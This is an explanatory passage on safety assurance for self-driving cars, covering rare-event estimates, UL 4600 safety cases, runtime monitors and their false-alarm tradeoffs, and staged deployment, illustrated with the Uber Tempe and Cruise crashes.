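Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and 50 kinds of event occur only once. Then about 0.5 per cent of future unusual events will be of a new kind, or about one every 200,000 miles. This estimate does not measure how dangerous those events will be, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds.

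### Safety cases

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It does not require a particular test or number of miles. Independent assessors examine the argument, and the developer has to keep checking its claims after deployment.

A safety case could expose assumptions that nobody has tested. For the Tempe car, it would have needed a claim that the operator would intervene in time, and the 18 phone violations were evidence against that claim. For the Cruise car, it would have needed a claim that pulling over after a collision was safe. An assessor might have asked about a person under the car, but even a well-organised safety case can omit a hazard that neither the developer nor the assessor has considered.

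### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and triggers a safer response when conditions look unfamiliar or the system's outputs are inconsistent. In Tempe, a monitor could have detected that the system kept changing its classification of an object ahead. The classification had changed several times by 2.6 seconds before impact. By the same rough calculation as before, the car could have stopped within Uber's braking limits if it had started braking 2.2 seconds before impact.

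The difficulty is false alarms, which were Uber's reason for holding back the brakes. Suppose unfamiliar situations would cause one crash per million miles, and a monitor prevents 80 per cent of these crashes but also brakes hard unnecessarily once every 1,000 miles. If one false alarm in 10,000 causes a crash, the monitor causes 0.1 crashes per million miles and prevents 0.8. If one in 1,000 does, the monitor causes 1 crash per million miles, which is more than it prevents. A gentler response, such as slowing down early, makes false alarms less dangerous but may not be enough in a real emergency.

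A monitor must also trigger a safe response. Cruise's car detected that it had hit something, but its response dragged the woman along the road. The wheel check that eventually stopped the car was also a runtime monitor, but it reacted 5.8 seconds after the impact and was designed to detect a malfunction rather than a person. Monitors also miss dangerous situations that resemble normal operation.

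### Staged deployment

Developers can limit the harm from events they have not foreseen by starting with a few cars, low speeds and familiar routes. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and stopped suppressing emergency braking by its own system.

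A small deployment reveals common problems but not rare ones. Each expansion to new roads can introduce events that could not have happened in the earlier stage. Because the cars are on public roads, developers may not discover a problem until someone is injured.

Regulators need to know what went wrong in one stage before they can decide whether to allow the next. Cruise's leaders acknowledged that they did not explain the dragging in their first meetings with regulators, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed by then did not establish that they meant to hide it. They had tried to play a video of the whole crash instead of describing the dragging themselves, but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's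 driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of this failure to disclose, according to Cruise.
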